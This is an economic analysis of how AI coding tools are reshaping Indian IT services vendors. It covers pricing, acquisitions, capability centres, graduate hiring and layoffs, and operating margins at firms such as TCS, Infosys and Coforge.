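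Suppose maintaining an insurer's claims system would cost either of two vendors $3 million a year. The usual fee is $6 million, and either could win the contract by bidding $4.5 million, 25% less. Other clients hear about the price, and a tenth of each vendor's similar work gets the same discount.

| | Large vendor | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Similar work for existing clients | $100m | $10m |
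| Profit on the new contract | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Revenue lost on existing work | $2.5m | $0.25m |
| Change in yearly profit | −$1.0m | +$1.25m |

The low bid pays off only if

π > x × p × R,

where π is the profit on the new contract, x is the discount, p is the share of existing work that gets the same discount, and R is the revenue from that work. Here, it pays off for any vendor with less than $60 million of similar work.

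A large vendor cannot protect itself for long by refusing to bid. If the small vendor wins at $4.5 million and the large vendor's clients hear about it, they may demand the discount anyway, and the large vendor will have lost the contract as well. The small vendor's advantage also shrinks as it grows, because each contract it wins adds to the revenue it has to protect. Persistent's clients are already asking for large price cuts.

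Singh denies that Coforge competes on price. When an analyst asked how much faster the firm could grow if it gave up a percentage point of margin, he said "solution-led selling does not warrant price discounting". Fersht's "flexible pricing" could include Coforge's subscriptions and delayed fees, so Fersht and Singh may not disagree.

### Growth with and without acquisitions

In the June quarter of 2026, dollar revenue rose from a year earlier by a third at Coforge and 16% at Persistent, compared with 1–3% at TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro. Dina (2026), in *Coforge says AI lifted margins. Rivals see 'AI deflation'*, noted that Coforge's growth rate was about twelve times what analysts expected for the six largest Indian firms over the full year.

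That comparison overstates Coforge's underlying growth because it includes Encora, which joined the group in May and contributed $100.7 million of Coforge's $592.2 million in revenue. Coforge's revenue a year earlier was $442 million, according to The Free Press Journal's *Coforge Posts Strong Q1FY26 Results, Big Growth In Revenue & Deals* (2025). Without Encora, revenue grew by about 11%, still about four times the forecast for the largest firms.

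Quarter-on-quarter growth was weaker. India Infoline (2026) noted that Encora supplied nearly all of the $103.1 million that Coforge added since March. Coforge's own business grew by only 1.1% in constant currency, or by 5.2% excluding the Indian government and data centre businesses it was closing. The 5.2% figure is a better guide to demand for what Coforge still sells, but the 1.1% figure is fairer for comparison with other vendors, whose results also include businesses they are winding down.

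The September quarter gives a clearer comparison.

| Firm | Revenue growth from the June quarter |
|---|---|
| Persistent | 7.8% |
| Coforge, without acquisitions | 3.8% |
| HCLTech | 2.3% |
| Infosys | 1.2% |
| TCS | 0.5% |
| Wipro | 0% |

Persistent's figure is in dollars and the others are in constant currency, but this barely affects the ranking. Coforge's total revenue rose 40.1% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Coforge Raises FY27 Margin Guidance as Q2 Contract Intake Hits $1.04 Billion* (2026). If Encora's monthly revenue stayed at its May and June average, the rest of Coforge grew by only about 8% over the year.

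Persistent Systems reported growth of 20.0% over the same year. It was buying Nagarro, a German engineering firm, and had secured about 94% of its shares. Nagarro's revenue is about €250 million a quarter, while Persistent's rose by only $35 million, so Persistent's figures clearly did not yet include Nagarro's. When they do, Persistent's total revenue will rise by more than half, and its growth figures will need the same adjustment as Coforge's.

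Much of Persistent Systems' latest growth may come from one client. In the June quarter, the company signed a contract with a large technology company worth more than $650 million over six and a half years, or about $25 million a quarter on average. If the contract was all new work and brought in that much from the start, it would account for more than two-thirds of the $35 million rise.

#### Is AI the reason?

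AI cannot be the only reason these firms are ahead, because they were growing quickly before clients used coding agents widely. Singh said Coforge had outperformed the industry for nine years, with average revenue growth of 21.7% a year. Some of that growth came from earlier acquisitions, such as Cigniti and SLK Global. In October 2025, *Coforge outshines in Q2 as tech rivals navigate haze* (Bardia, 2025) attributed the company's fifth straight quarter of growing faster than its rivals to demand from banks and travel companies.

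Tech Mahindra's growth also suggests that size does not explain everything. Business Standard reported that this large vendor grew 7.2%, close to the 8% estimated above for Coforge's existing business, even though Tech Mahindra had refused to match rivals' most aggressive bids.

#### How much business are the large firms losing?

In the September quarter, Persistent's revenue was about $81 million higher than a year earlier, and revenue from Coforge's existing business was perhaps $40 million higher. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech together have revenue of roughly $16 billion a quarter. Even if all of this extra revenue had come from these three firms, it would have reduced their combined growth by only about 0.7 percentage points.

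Other mid-sized firms would add to this, but some of their growth comes from new spending or from business taken from Western vendors. Competition from smaller firms probably hurts larger ones more through lower prices than through lost contracts, since a client can use a low bid to negotiate a discount without switching vendors.

Analysts expect the gap to narrow but not close. Consensus forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026) put Coforge's growth in rupees at 49% in FY27, mostly because of Encora, then 14% in FY28 and 13% in FY29.

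Large firms are relying on acquisitions too. After the September results, BNP Paribas India reviewed five large and ten mid-sized vendors and found that their forecasts had fallen more sharply when acquisitions were excluded. It concluded that FY27 revenue without acquisitions would probably be lower than in FY26, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026).

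### Work that leaves vendors altogether

Some clients now use AI to do work they once gave to vendors. Vendors disagree about how often this happens, but they could all be right if clients mostly take back small jobs. A company that once paid a vendor $50,000 to connect two systems might now give the task to an employee with a coding agent. The vendor would see only that the client had stopped ordering small projects. Such cases could explain part of the shortage of small deals that Fersht described.

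#### Global capability centres

A client can also move work to its own global capability centre (GCC) in India. It then pays engineers wages similar to those a vendor pays, without paying for the vendor's profit, and it keeps any savings from AI immediately instead of negotiating for them when a contract is renewed. But it has to pay for managers, offices and recruitment even if the centre is small.

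Suppose the insurer could hire engineers in India at the same cost as the vendor, $20 an hour, but had to spend another $1.5 million a year to run a separate centre. The vendor's fees in this table follow the earlier bargaining example, with a rival that also uses AI.

| Hours of work | Vendor's fee | New GCC | Existing GCC with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000, before AI | $6.0m | $5.5m | $4.0m |
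| 150,000 | $4.6m | $4.5m | $3.0m |
| 100,000 | $3.2m | $3.5m | $2.0m |

AI makes a new centre less attractive here, because the $1.5 million is spread over fewer hours and the vendor has cut its fee. But a company that already runs a large GCC has paid the fixed costs, so it can take on work like the insurer's for much less than a vendor would charge. AI may also free some of the centre's engineers to do that work. Vendors therefore face a greater threat from clients with large GCCs than from those still deciding whether to open one.

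Work can also move from a GCC to a vendor, when a company sells the centre and buys the same services back under contract. AI could make such sales more attractive. If a centre employs 1,000 engineers and AI removes the need for 250 of them, the owner must lay people off, find them other work or pay about $5 million a year for idle staff. A vendor with 50,000 employees and 13% attrition replaces about 6,500 people a year, so it could easily move the 250 into other jobs.

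The vendor gains revenue and a long contract, but the seller will probably demand falling fees in return. As with Encora, investors would need to separate acquired revenue from growth in the vendor's existing business.

### AI companies as partners and rivals

Indian vendors buy much of their AI from the companies that build the models, and earn money by helping clients use it. Coforge used GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Opus to modernise a financial technology company's developer portal, and said this helped it win another modernisation project from the same client. It also sells services to help clients control their token bills and assess security weaknesses related to Mythos, another Anthropic model.

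But AI companies have started selling services to the same clients. Singh told analysts that "model providers themselves are now in the field", offering services on their own clouds. He did not name any or say that Coforge had lost work to them.

AI companies and IT vendors seem likely to compete mainly for the work of designing clients' first AI agents. In the insurer's maintenance contract, the vendor earns $4.6 million a year and spends about $200,000 of it on tokens. An AI company can collect that $200,000 without employing the 94 or so engineers who do the work, so it has little reason to bid for the whole contract. It has more reason to send a few engineers to help a client design its first agents, because the client may then use the same company's models for years. Vendors also want this design work because it can lead to larger contracts.

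This division could change if agents took over most of the maintenance. If AI cut the original 200,000 hours by 80% and token use rose fivefold, the remaining labour would cost $800,000 and the AI bill would be $1 million. The AI company would then account for more of the service's cost than the vendor's engineers, and it might prefer to sell the finished service itself.

For now, vendors have an advantage with clients that don't want to depend on one AI company. Singh said smart clients were avoiding commitments to any single model or cloud provider. A vendor can recommend whichever model suits the task, while an AI company will favour its own. But the AI company knows its models better and can prepare for new versions before anyone else.

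### How vendors are changing their strategies

#### Engineers inside client teams

TCS is placing more engineers in clients' teams to speed up the clients' adoption of AI. Coforge does the same and calls them "forward deployed engineers". These engineers can learn how a client works and spot further projects, which matters when clients are still deciding what to use AI for.

These engineers are expensive if they work in the US. In the 100-person team from the first section, each US engineer brings in $136,000 a year and costs $130,000, while each engineer in India brings in $48,000 and costs $20,000. To earn as much surplus from a US engineer as from one in India, the vendor would have to raise the US hourly rate from $85 to about $99, or the US engineer could bring in enough extra work to keep one more colleague in India busy. Embedding engineers therefore makes sense as a way to win work,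 even if it earns little directly.

#### Acquisitions

TCS is also looking for AI companies to buy, but the mid-sized firms have made the boldest purchases relative to their size. Coforge gained 9,256 employees by buying Encora. Persistent Systems has a deal for Nagarro, which has about 18,500 employees in more than 40 countries and yearly revenue of €1 billion, according to a stock exchange filing by Persistent Systems (2026). Both deals add many staff, although the two firms' leaders play down the importance of size. The deals also bring skills, clients and a presence in new regions, which Persistent gave as reasons for its purchase.

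Such purchases carry risks. Coforge paid for Encora largely in shares, whose price fell by a third between signing and closing, and it also borrowed $550 million. If AI reduces the price of Encora's engineering work, Coforge will have to repay the same debt from lower revenue.

#### Shorter projects

Gartner's Biswajit Maity told The Week that clients increasingly prefer short AI pilots and small improvements over long outsourcing deals. TCS now talks of using AI to deliver work in 12–16 weeks, according to Dev Chandrasekhar of Transcendum. At that pace, a team needs three or four new projects a year to stay busy.

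Short projects may be temporary. Ashutosh Sharma, a research director at Forrester, thinks clients and vendors are being cautious with a new technology and that deals will grow as the economy improves. Some clients are already signing large deals. Coforge won a five-year contract worth more than $230 million from a UK public-sector client in July, and its total orders in the September quarter were about double those of a year earlier.

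### Will clients still need vendors?

Anand Mahindra, chairman of Tech Mahindra, told shareholders in July that AI would make IT services more important. Most large companies have old systems and scattered data and face complex regulations, so they cannot simply plug AI in, according to IANS's *AI will transform, not diminish, India's IT services industry* (2026). Mahindra compared AI to a smartphone, which is valuable mainly for the apps and networks around it. He thinks clients will need vendors to connect AI to their systems, adapt it and control it.

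Mahindra was defending his own company, but clients' behaviour partly supports him. During the June-quarter results season, vendors reported that clients wanted better data and clear rules for overseeing AI before committing to large projects. For example, an insurer cannot let an AI agent settle claims if its customer records are spread across three systems with conflicting data. Coforge says AI-written code is cheap to produce but expensive to maintain, and it expects clients to pay vendors to manage their AI agents.

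AI also makes integration cheaper, which weakens this argument. Coforge said its AI tool had cut the effort of documenting a car maker's old systems by 70% and the time to modernise them by half. A client could use similar tools to do more of the work itself or finish it with a much smaller team. Once it has replaced its old systems, it also needs fewer people who understand them.

Better documentation also makes it easier to change vendors. If AI halves the insurer's $500,000 switching cost in the bargaining example, the current vendor's fee for the same work falls from $4.6 million to $4.4 million. Knowledge of long-standing customers, which Coforge's president, John Speight, counts among the firm's strengths, is worth less if an agent can recover much of it from the code. Knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a bank handles one group of customers differently, will be harder to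 recover.

The industry could shrink even if Mahindra is right that clients will still need vendors. If AI reduces the insurer's maintenance team from 125 engineers to 94, and a three-year integration project employs another 20, the vendor has 114 engineers on the account during the project and 94 afterwards. To keep all 125 busy, it needs new work for 31 engineers every year. Clients that used to split their work among several vendors may also need only one.

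Integration work should therefore protect vendors for several years, especially at banks and insurers with many old systems. Whether it can permanently replace the lost maintenance work depends on how often clients add new AI systems and how many people those systems need to run. Vendors with little maintenance revenue can grow on integration work alone, but the largest firms also have to make up for the maintenance revenue they lose.

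## What happens to hiring and profit margins?

The largest Indian vendors still hire thousands of graduates a year, although cutting that hiring would be the easiest way for a vendor that needs fewer hours of work to save money. The only mass layoffs announced so far, at TCS, mainly affected mid-level and senior staff. Operating margins at TCS and Infosys have changed little, which suggests they are keeping little of what AI saves.

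### Why fewer hours mean fewer juniors

Junior engineers do much of the work that AI does best, such as writing code to clear instructions and running tests. Senior engineers spend more of their time on design, review and talking to clients. Hiring fewer graduates also avoids the severance a vendor would have to pay if it laid off employees.

A vendor can shrink without layoffs by hiring fewer people than leave. At 13% attrition, a vendor with 350,000 employees loses 45,500 people a year, so hiring 35,500 would cut its workforce by 10,000.

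The next table shows a team in India before and after AI cuts its hours by 25%. The pay levels are illustrative, but they give the same average cost of $20,000 as the example in the first section.

| | Yearly cost per person | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineers | $10,000 | 60 | 35 |
| Mid-level engineers | $28,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Senior engineers | $56,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole team | | 100 | 75 |
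| Total cost | | $2.0m | $1.75m |
| Average cost per person | | $20,000 | $23,333 |

The team shrinks by 25%, but its cost falls by only 12.5%. If the client keeps paying $30 an hour, the fee drops from $4.8 million to $3.6 million, and the share left after paying the team falls from 58% to 51%. The vendor would have to charge $35 an hour to get back to 58%. It could argue that its average engineer is now more experienced, but a rival might still offer $30.

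The smaller team also trains fewer people for senior posts. If 13% of the mid-level and senior engineers leave each year, the vendor has to replace about five. If a tenth of the juniors become ready for promotion each year, 60 juniors provide six candidates, but 35 provide three or four. The vendor would have to promote people sooner or recruit from its rivals, and if every vendor did the same, experienced engineers would become more expensive. The savings on graduates would appear in a vendor's accounts immediately, several years before this cost.

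### The TCS layoffs

TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025 under a plan that covered about 2% of its staff. As of August 2026, it was the only Indian vendor to have announced mass layoffs since generative AI spread, Reuters reported. TCS attributed the cuts to redundant skills and its inability to redeploy some employees, according to Republic World's *Tata Consultancy Services Q2 FY 26 Results Out*. AI could have contributed to both problems, but so could weak demand.

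TCS's headcount fell by more than the planned layoffs. It dropped by 19,755 between July and September 2025, to 593,314, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) puts the layoffs at nearly 20,000, but this appears to be the net fall in headcount, which also includes people who resigned and weren't replaced. FilingReader (2025), which summarises company filings, put the number of people TCS had let go by mid-October at 1% of its workforce, or about 6,000. They were mainly mid-level and senior employees.

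This pattern differs from the example above, but it makes financial sense. Laying off five of the team's senior engineers would save $280,000 a year, while doing without 25 juniors would save $250,000. A vendor that can no longer find paid work for its expensive staff has a strong reason to cut them, even if AI replaces less of their work.

### Headcount and graduate hiring

The three largest Indian vendors employed slightly more people in September 2026 than a year earlier.

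| Firm | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 593,798 | 598,056 | +0.8% |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 328,062 | 332,542 | +0.2% |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 223,889 | 230,339 | +1.6% |

TCS gave its June figure on its July results call, and its September figure comes from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). The Infosys figures come from the company's fact sheet, as reported in EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). The HCLTech figures come from a stock exchange filing described in IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

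TCS still has about 14,700 fewer employees than in September 2024, when it had 612,724 (TCS, 2024).

Business Standard reported that the five largest vendors together added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The TCS cuts lowered the 2025 figure, so the comparison overstates the recovery.

Revenue at the three firms in the table grew by 1.5–2.8% over the year in constant currency, and revenue per employee grew by 1–2%. AI may have raised productivity by more than that, because revenue per employee also depends on fees. If each engineer completes 10% more work but the fee for each job falls by 9%, revenue per employee barely changes.

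#### Graduates

HCLTech hired 7,192 graduates between April and September 2026, but its total workforce grew by only 3,158. The rest of its workforce therefore shrank by about 4,000. It hired 6,136 of those graduates in the September quarter, so figures for a single quarter can be misleading.

Infosys hired 8,000 graduates in the same six months, a third fewer than the 12,000 or more it reported a year earlier. It still expects to hire 20,000 in FY27, which would require 12,000 in the second half. TCS has reported hiring 10,000 graduates and expects to reach 25,000 for the year. Wipro had hired only 1,000 by October but hopes to at least match last year's 7,500.

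Changes in total headcount are a poor guide to graduate hiring. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, cite a report that the combined headcount of India's top IT firms grew by only 17 in the first nine months of FY26, and interpret this as a sharp contraction in entry-level demand. But Infosys alone hired more than 12,000 graduates in the first six of those months, and job cuts at TCS lowered the total.

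Experienced staff in routine jobs may be under more pressure than new graduates. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring, particularly among people with 5–12 years of experience in software maintenance, manual testing and infrastructure support. She said overall IT hiring had fallen by 3%, while hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles was growing by about 16% a year. People who lose routine jobs may not have the skills for those roles.

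### What happened after companies adopted Copilot?

The best evidence that AI reduces hiring without causing layoffs comes from companies outside India. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 firms headquartered in the Americas and Europe, which employ 38% of US programmers. All of them were already managing their code on GitHub when it launched a version of Copilot for large companies in January 2023.

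Raymond and Dillon used a natural experiment because the firms that bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and were already slowing down, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Each firm's GitHub contract had a review date set before Copilot's launch. These reviews bring together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who have to approve new software, so they are a convenient time to add Copilot. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

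Firms that had reached their review hired 7.6% fewer technical staff after a year than firms that had not. But the review changed when firms adopted Copilot at only about a fifth of them. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect at those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they hired 29% fewer technical staff per quarter, or about 39 people instead of 55.

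The 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% figure is more reliable because it is statistically significant, but it is an average that includes many firms whose adoption did not depend on the review.

The researchers found no significant change in departures or in total technical headcount. Firms posted fewer technical jobs but filled them about as quickly as before, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, and later reviews did not reduce the hiring of accountants, so a general budget cut at review time is an unlikely explanation.

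#### Which jobs disappeared?

Firms cut back mainly on junior jobs that involved a lot of coding. Among the firms that adopted Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers showed no clear change. The share of junior technical recruits who entered coding-heavy roles fell from 72% to 52%.

Firms also became more selective when hiring experienced software engineers. After a review, new hires in these jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a graduate degree. Junior developers at Microsoft seem to have gained the most from Copilot, but a firm whose juniors work faster may need fewer of them.

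Technical hiring at the firms in the study fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that drop to Copilot. The 51% figure assumes that every adopter reacted like those whose adoption depended on the review. Rising interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could explain much of the rest.

#### Did the jobs move to India?

AI could make engineers in India more attractive to hire by helping them understand unfamiliar systems and communicate with colleagues abroad. But it could replace the clearly defined tasks that companies tend to send offshore. Raymond and Dillon found no evidence that firms shifted hiring towards India. Their central estimate was that technical hiring fell by 6% in India, compared with 3% in the firms' home countries.

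The estimate for India is too imprecise to distinguish a fall from a rise, as it is consistent with anything from a 35% fall to a 36% rise. It also covers only the firms' own employees in India, many of whom probably work in GCCs, so it doesn't show whether the firms bought more or less work from Indian vendors.

The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Coding agents could reduce hiring further, although Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted them, using data that run to March 2026.

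### Studies of Indian firms

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a July working paper, covers 13 listed Indian vendors between FY10 and FY25 and scores each one by the share of its business that AI language models could affect. After 2022, annual net hiring at the highly exposed vendors fell from 8.3% of their workforce to 3.1%. At vendors that specialise in engineering research and development, which are less exposed, it stayed near 7.7%.

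These averages could reflect differences in demand. Banks and retailers may have cut their software budgets for reasons unrelated to AI, while carmakers kept paying for engineering. The main statistical model compares each firm with its own past and with the other firms in the same year. In this model, exposure had almost no relationship with net hiring, and the estimate was imprecise. The relationship was stronger and statistically significant when the analysis included only the firms and years with better data.

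With 13 firms, one or two unusual companies could change the result. The data end in March 2025, before the TCS layoffs, and net hiring is the number of new recruits minus the number of people who leave. The paper is weak evidence about how much AI has reduced hiring and gives no direct evidence about graduates.

A much larger survey found a modest slowdown in hiring. The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank, surveyed 651 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. According to its report, *AI and Jobs*, hiring had slowed mainly at entry level, demand for mid-level workers had grown and total employment was still rising. Raymond and Dillon also found that juniors are affected first. But they found that firms cut junior hiring most in coding-heavy jobs, while ICRIER found that demand grew most in the occupations most exposed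 to AI.

OpenAI supported the ICRIER study, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *India's IT Industry Adopts Generative AI While Avoiding Large-Scale Job Losses*. The company has an interest in reassuring findings about jobs. A survey of firms also cannot easily separate the effect of AI from that of weak demand.

World Bank research on South Asia found a larger effect in the most vulnerable jobs. After the release of ChatGPT, job listings fell by about 20% in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and depend least on human judgement, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. That description could fit some back-office work better than software engineering.

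### Is the staffing pyramid disappearing?

V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone" because coding agents can do basic coding. Hiring plans do not yet support this. TCS plans to hire 25,000 graduates in a year, which it would not do if it had no use for junior staff.

AI could even give vendors a reason to hire graduates. If AI tools allowed juniors to do some mid-level work, a vendor could replace ten mid-level engineers on the example team with ten graduates and save $180,000 a year, or 9% of the team's original cost. This would fit the layoffs at TCS and the trouble TeamLease sees among people with 5–12 years of experience. But it would also leave the team with fewer experienced engineers to check what the AI produces.

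Tech Mahindra expects to keep hiring graduates but to change their work, its chief people officer, Richard Lobo, said in *AI to reshape IT career ladder, promotions to hinge on skills* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Graduates would spend less time on routine tasks and more on testing solutions and solving problems with AI tools. He said companies would have to invest in simulators and other training to teach graduates how clients' businesses work, which earlier recruits could partly learn through routine work.

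Lobo also expects fewer layers of management, with each manager overseeing a larger team of people and AI agents. The pyramid could therefore shrink in the middle as well as at the base. TCS told analysts that it was gradually moving to a "more skill-centric employee pyramid", and that more than half of its experienced recruits already had next-generation skills. It did not publish how many employees it has at each level, so outsiders cannot check how far its pyramid has changed.

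### What moves profit margins?

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. Besides AI, it depends on pay, exchange rates, fees and the mix of junior and senior staff. The next table applies one change at a time to the 100-person team from the first section, which had revenue of $7 million and a margin of 17.1%.

| Change | New margin |
|---|---|
| Pay in India rises by 8% | 15.4% |
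| Each dollar buys 9% more rupees | 18.9% |
| More juniors reduce the average cost of staff in India by 5% | 18.2% |
| Fees fall by 3.5%, staff costs stay the same | 14.1% |
| Fees and staff costs both fall by 3.5% | 16.6% |

A fee cut lowers the vendor's profit margin much more if the vendor cannot reduce its staff costs to match. Even if it can, the margin falls a little because overheads stay the same.

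Margins were stable or rising at all five of the largest vendors in the September quarter, according to *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

| Firm | June quarter of 2026 | September quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Infosys | 21.1% | 21.0% |
| HCLTech | 16.9% | 18.2% |
| Wipro | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Tech Mahindra | 14.4% | 14.8% |

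The Infosys figure for June comes from Infosys (2026), which also kept the company's FY27 margin forecast at 20–22%.

#### Pay and staffing

TCS's margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the June quarter, mostly because of annual pay rises. The chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, said the raises had reduced it by 1.7 points. A weaker rupee and greater efficiency offset part of that reduction.

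HCLTech's pay raises took effect on 1 October, just after the quarter in which its margin jumped, so some of the improvement may disappear in the December quarter.

TCS is also paying for more people than it needs. Seksaria said in October that the firm had expanded its bench and hired more subcontractors to meet short-term demand. Tougher US visa rules have also pushed vendors towards local subcontractors. HCLTech and Infosys expected their subcontracting costs to stay stable.

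#### The rupee

The weaker rupee has helped every vendor that earns dollars and pays salaries in India. TCS's revenue rose 11.2% in rupees over the year to September 2026 but only 2.8% in constant currency, according to Business Standard's *TCS Q2 review* (2026).

For the team in the table, a rupee fall of about this size adds almost two percentage points to the margin. Real vendors may gain less because they hedge against currency changes. Still, if a vendor's margin stayed flat while the rupee weakened, other factors probably reduced it. The brokerage Anand Rathi made a similar point about the June quarter, when the median margin of large vendors was about 16.3% even though the rupee had fallen by about 3.3%. It blamed pay rises, AI deflation and competition, according to *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics*.

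### Are vendors keeping any of the productivity gain?

A vendor can pass all of its savings from AI on to its clients and still report the same margin, so a stable margin does not show that the vendor kept a share of them. In the insurer's maintenance contract, AI cuts the hours by 25%, and the vendor moves the freed staff to other work.

| | Fee | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6.0m | $2.0m | 33% |
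| Client receives the whole saving | $4.5m | $1.5m | 33% |
| Equal split | $5.25m | $2.25m | 43% |
| Vendor keeps the whole saving | $6.0m | $3.0m | 50% |

If vendors were keeping much of the savings, their margins should be rising. TCS's margin was 24% in the September quarter of 2022, before generative AI spread, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Net Profit Rises 8% To Rs 10,431 Crore In September Quarter*. It was 24.1% two years later and 24% in September 2026. If TCS had kept savings worth 2% of its costs each year, with everything else unchanged, its margin would have risen by about six points over the four years.

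TCS's margin was higher in the September quarter of 2025, at 25.2%, but this excluded severance pay, according to The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025). Asianet Newsable reported that TCS booked a restructuring cost of ₹1,135 crore (₹11.35 billion) that quarter. Including that cost would have lowered the margin to about 23.5%.

TCS's net profit rose by 14.9% over the following year, partly because the restructuring cost had reduced the 2025 figure. Operating profit before that cost rose by only about 6% in rupees. After adjusting for the weaker rupee, it fell by about 2%, while revenue grew by 2.8%.

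In July, TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, said the productivity gain the company passed to clients was around 10–15% in most places. He said clients often responded by giving TCS more work, so its revenue did not fall much. He did not say how large the total gain was, so it is impossible to calculate the share TCS kept.

Vendors may also be spending the savings on raises, AI tools and a larger bench. In that case, AI has helped them even though their margins have not risen, because those costs would otherwise have reduced their profit. But without AI, they might have faced less pressure to lower their fees.

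HCLTech and Tech Mahindra offer the best evidence that vendors are keeping some of the savings from AI. HCLTech said its internal use of AI had helped raise its margin, and Tech Mahindra said it was using AI to reduce the effort needed on fixed-price and outcome-based contracts. Vendors can keep the savings on fixed-price work until renewal, so margins should rise temporarily. But neither firm published how much of its improvement came from AI. HCLTech's December-quarter results will be more informative, because they will include its October pay rises.
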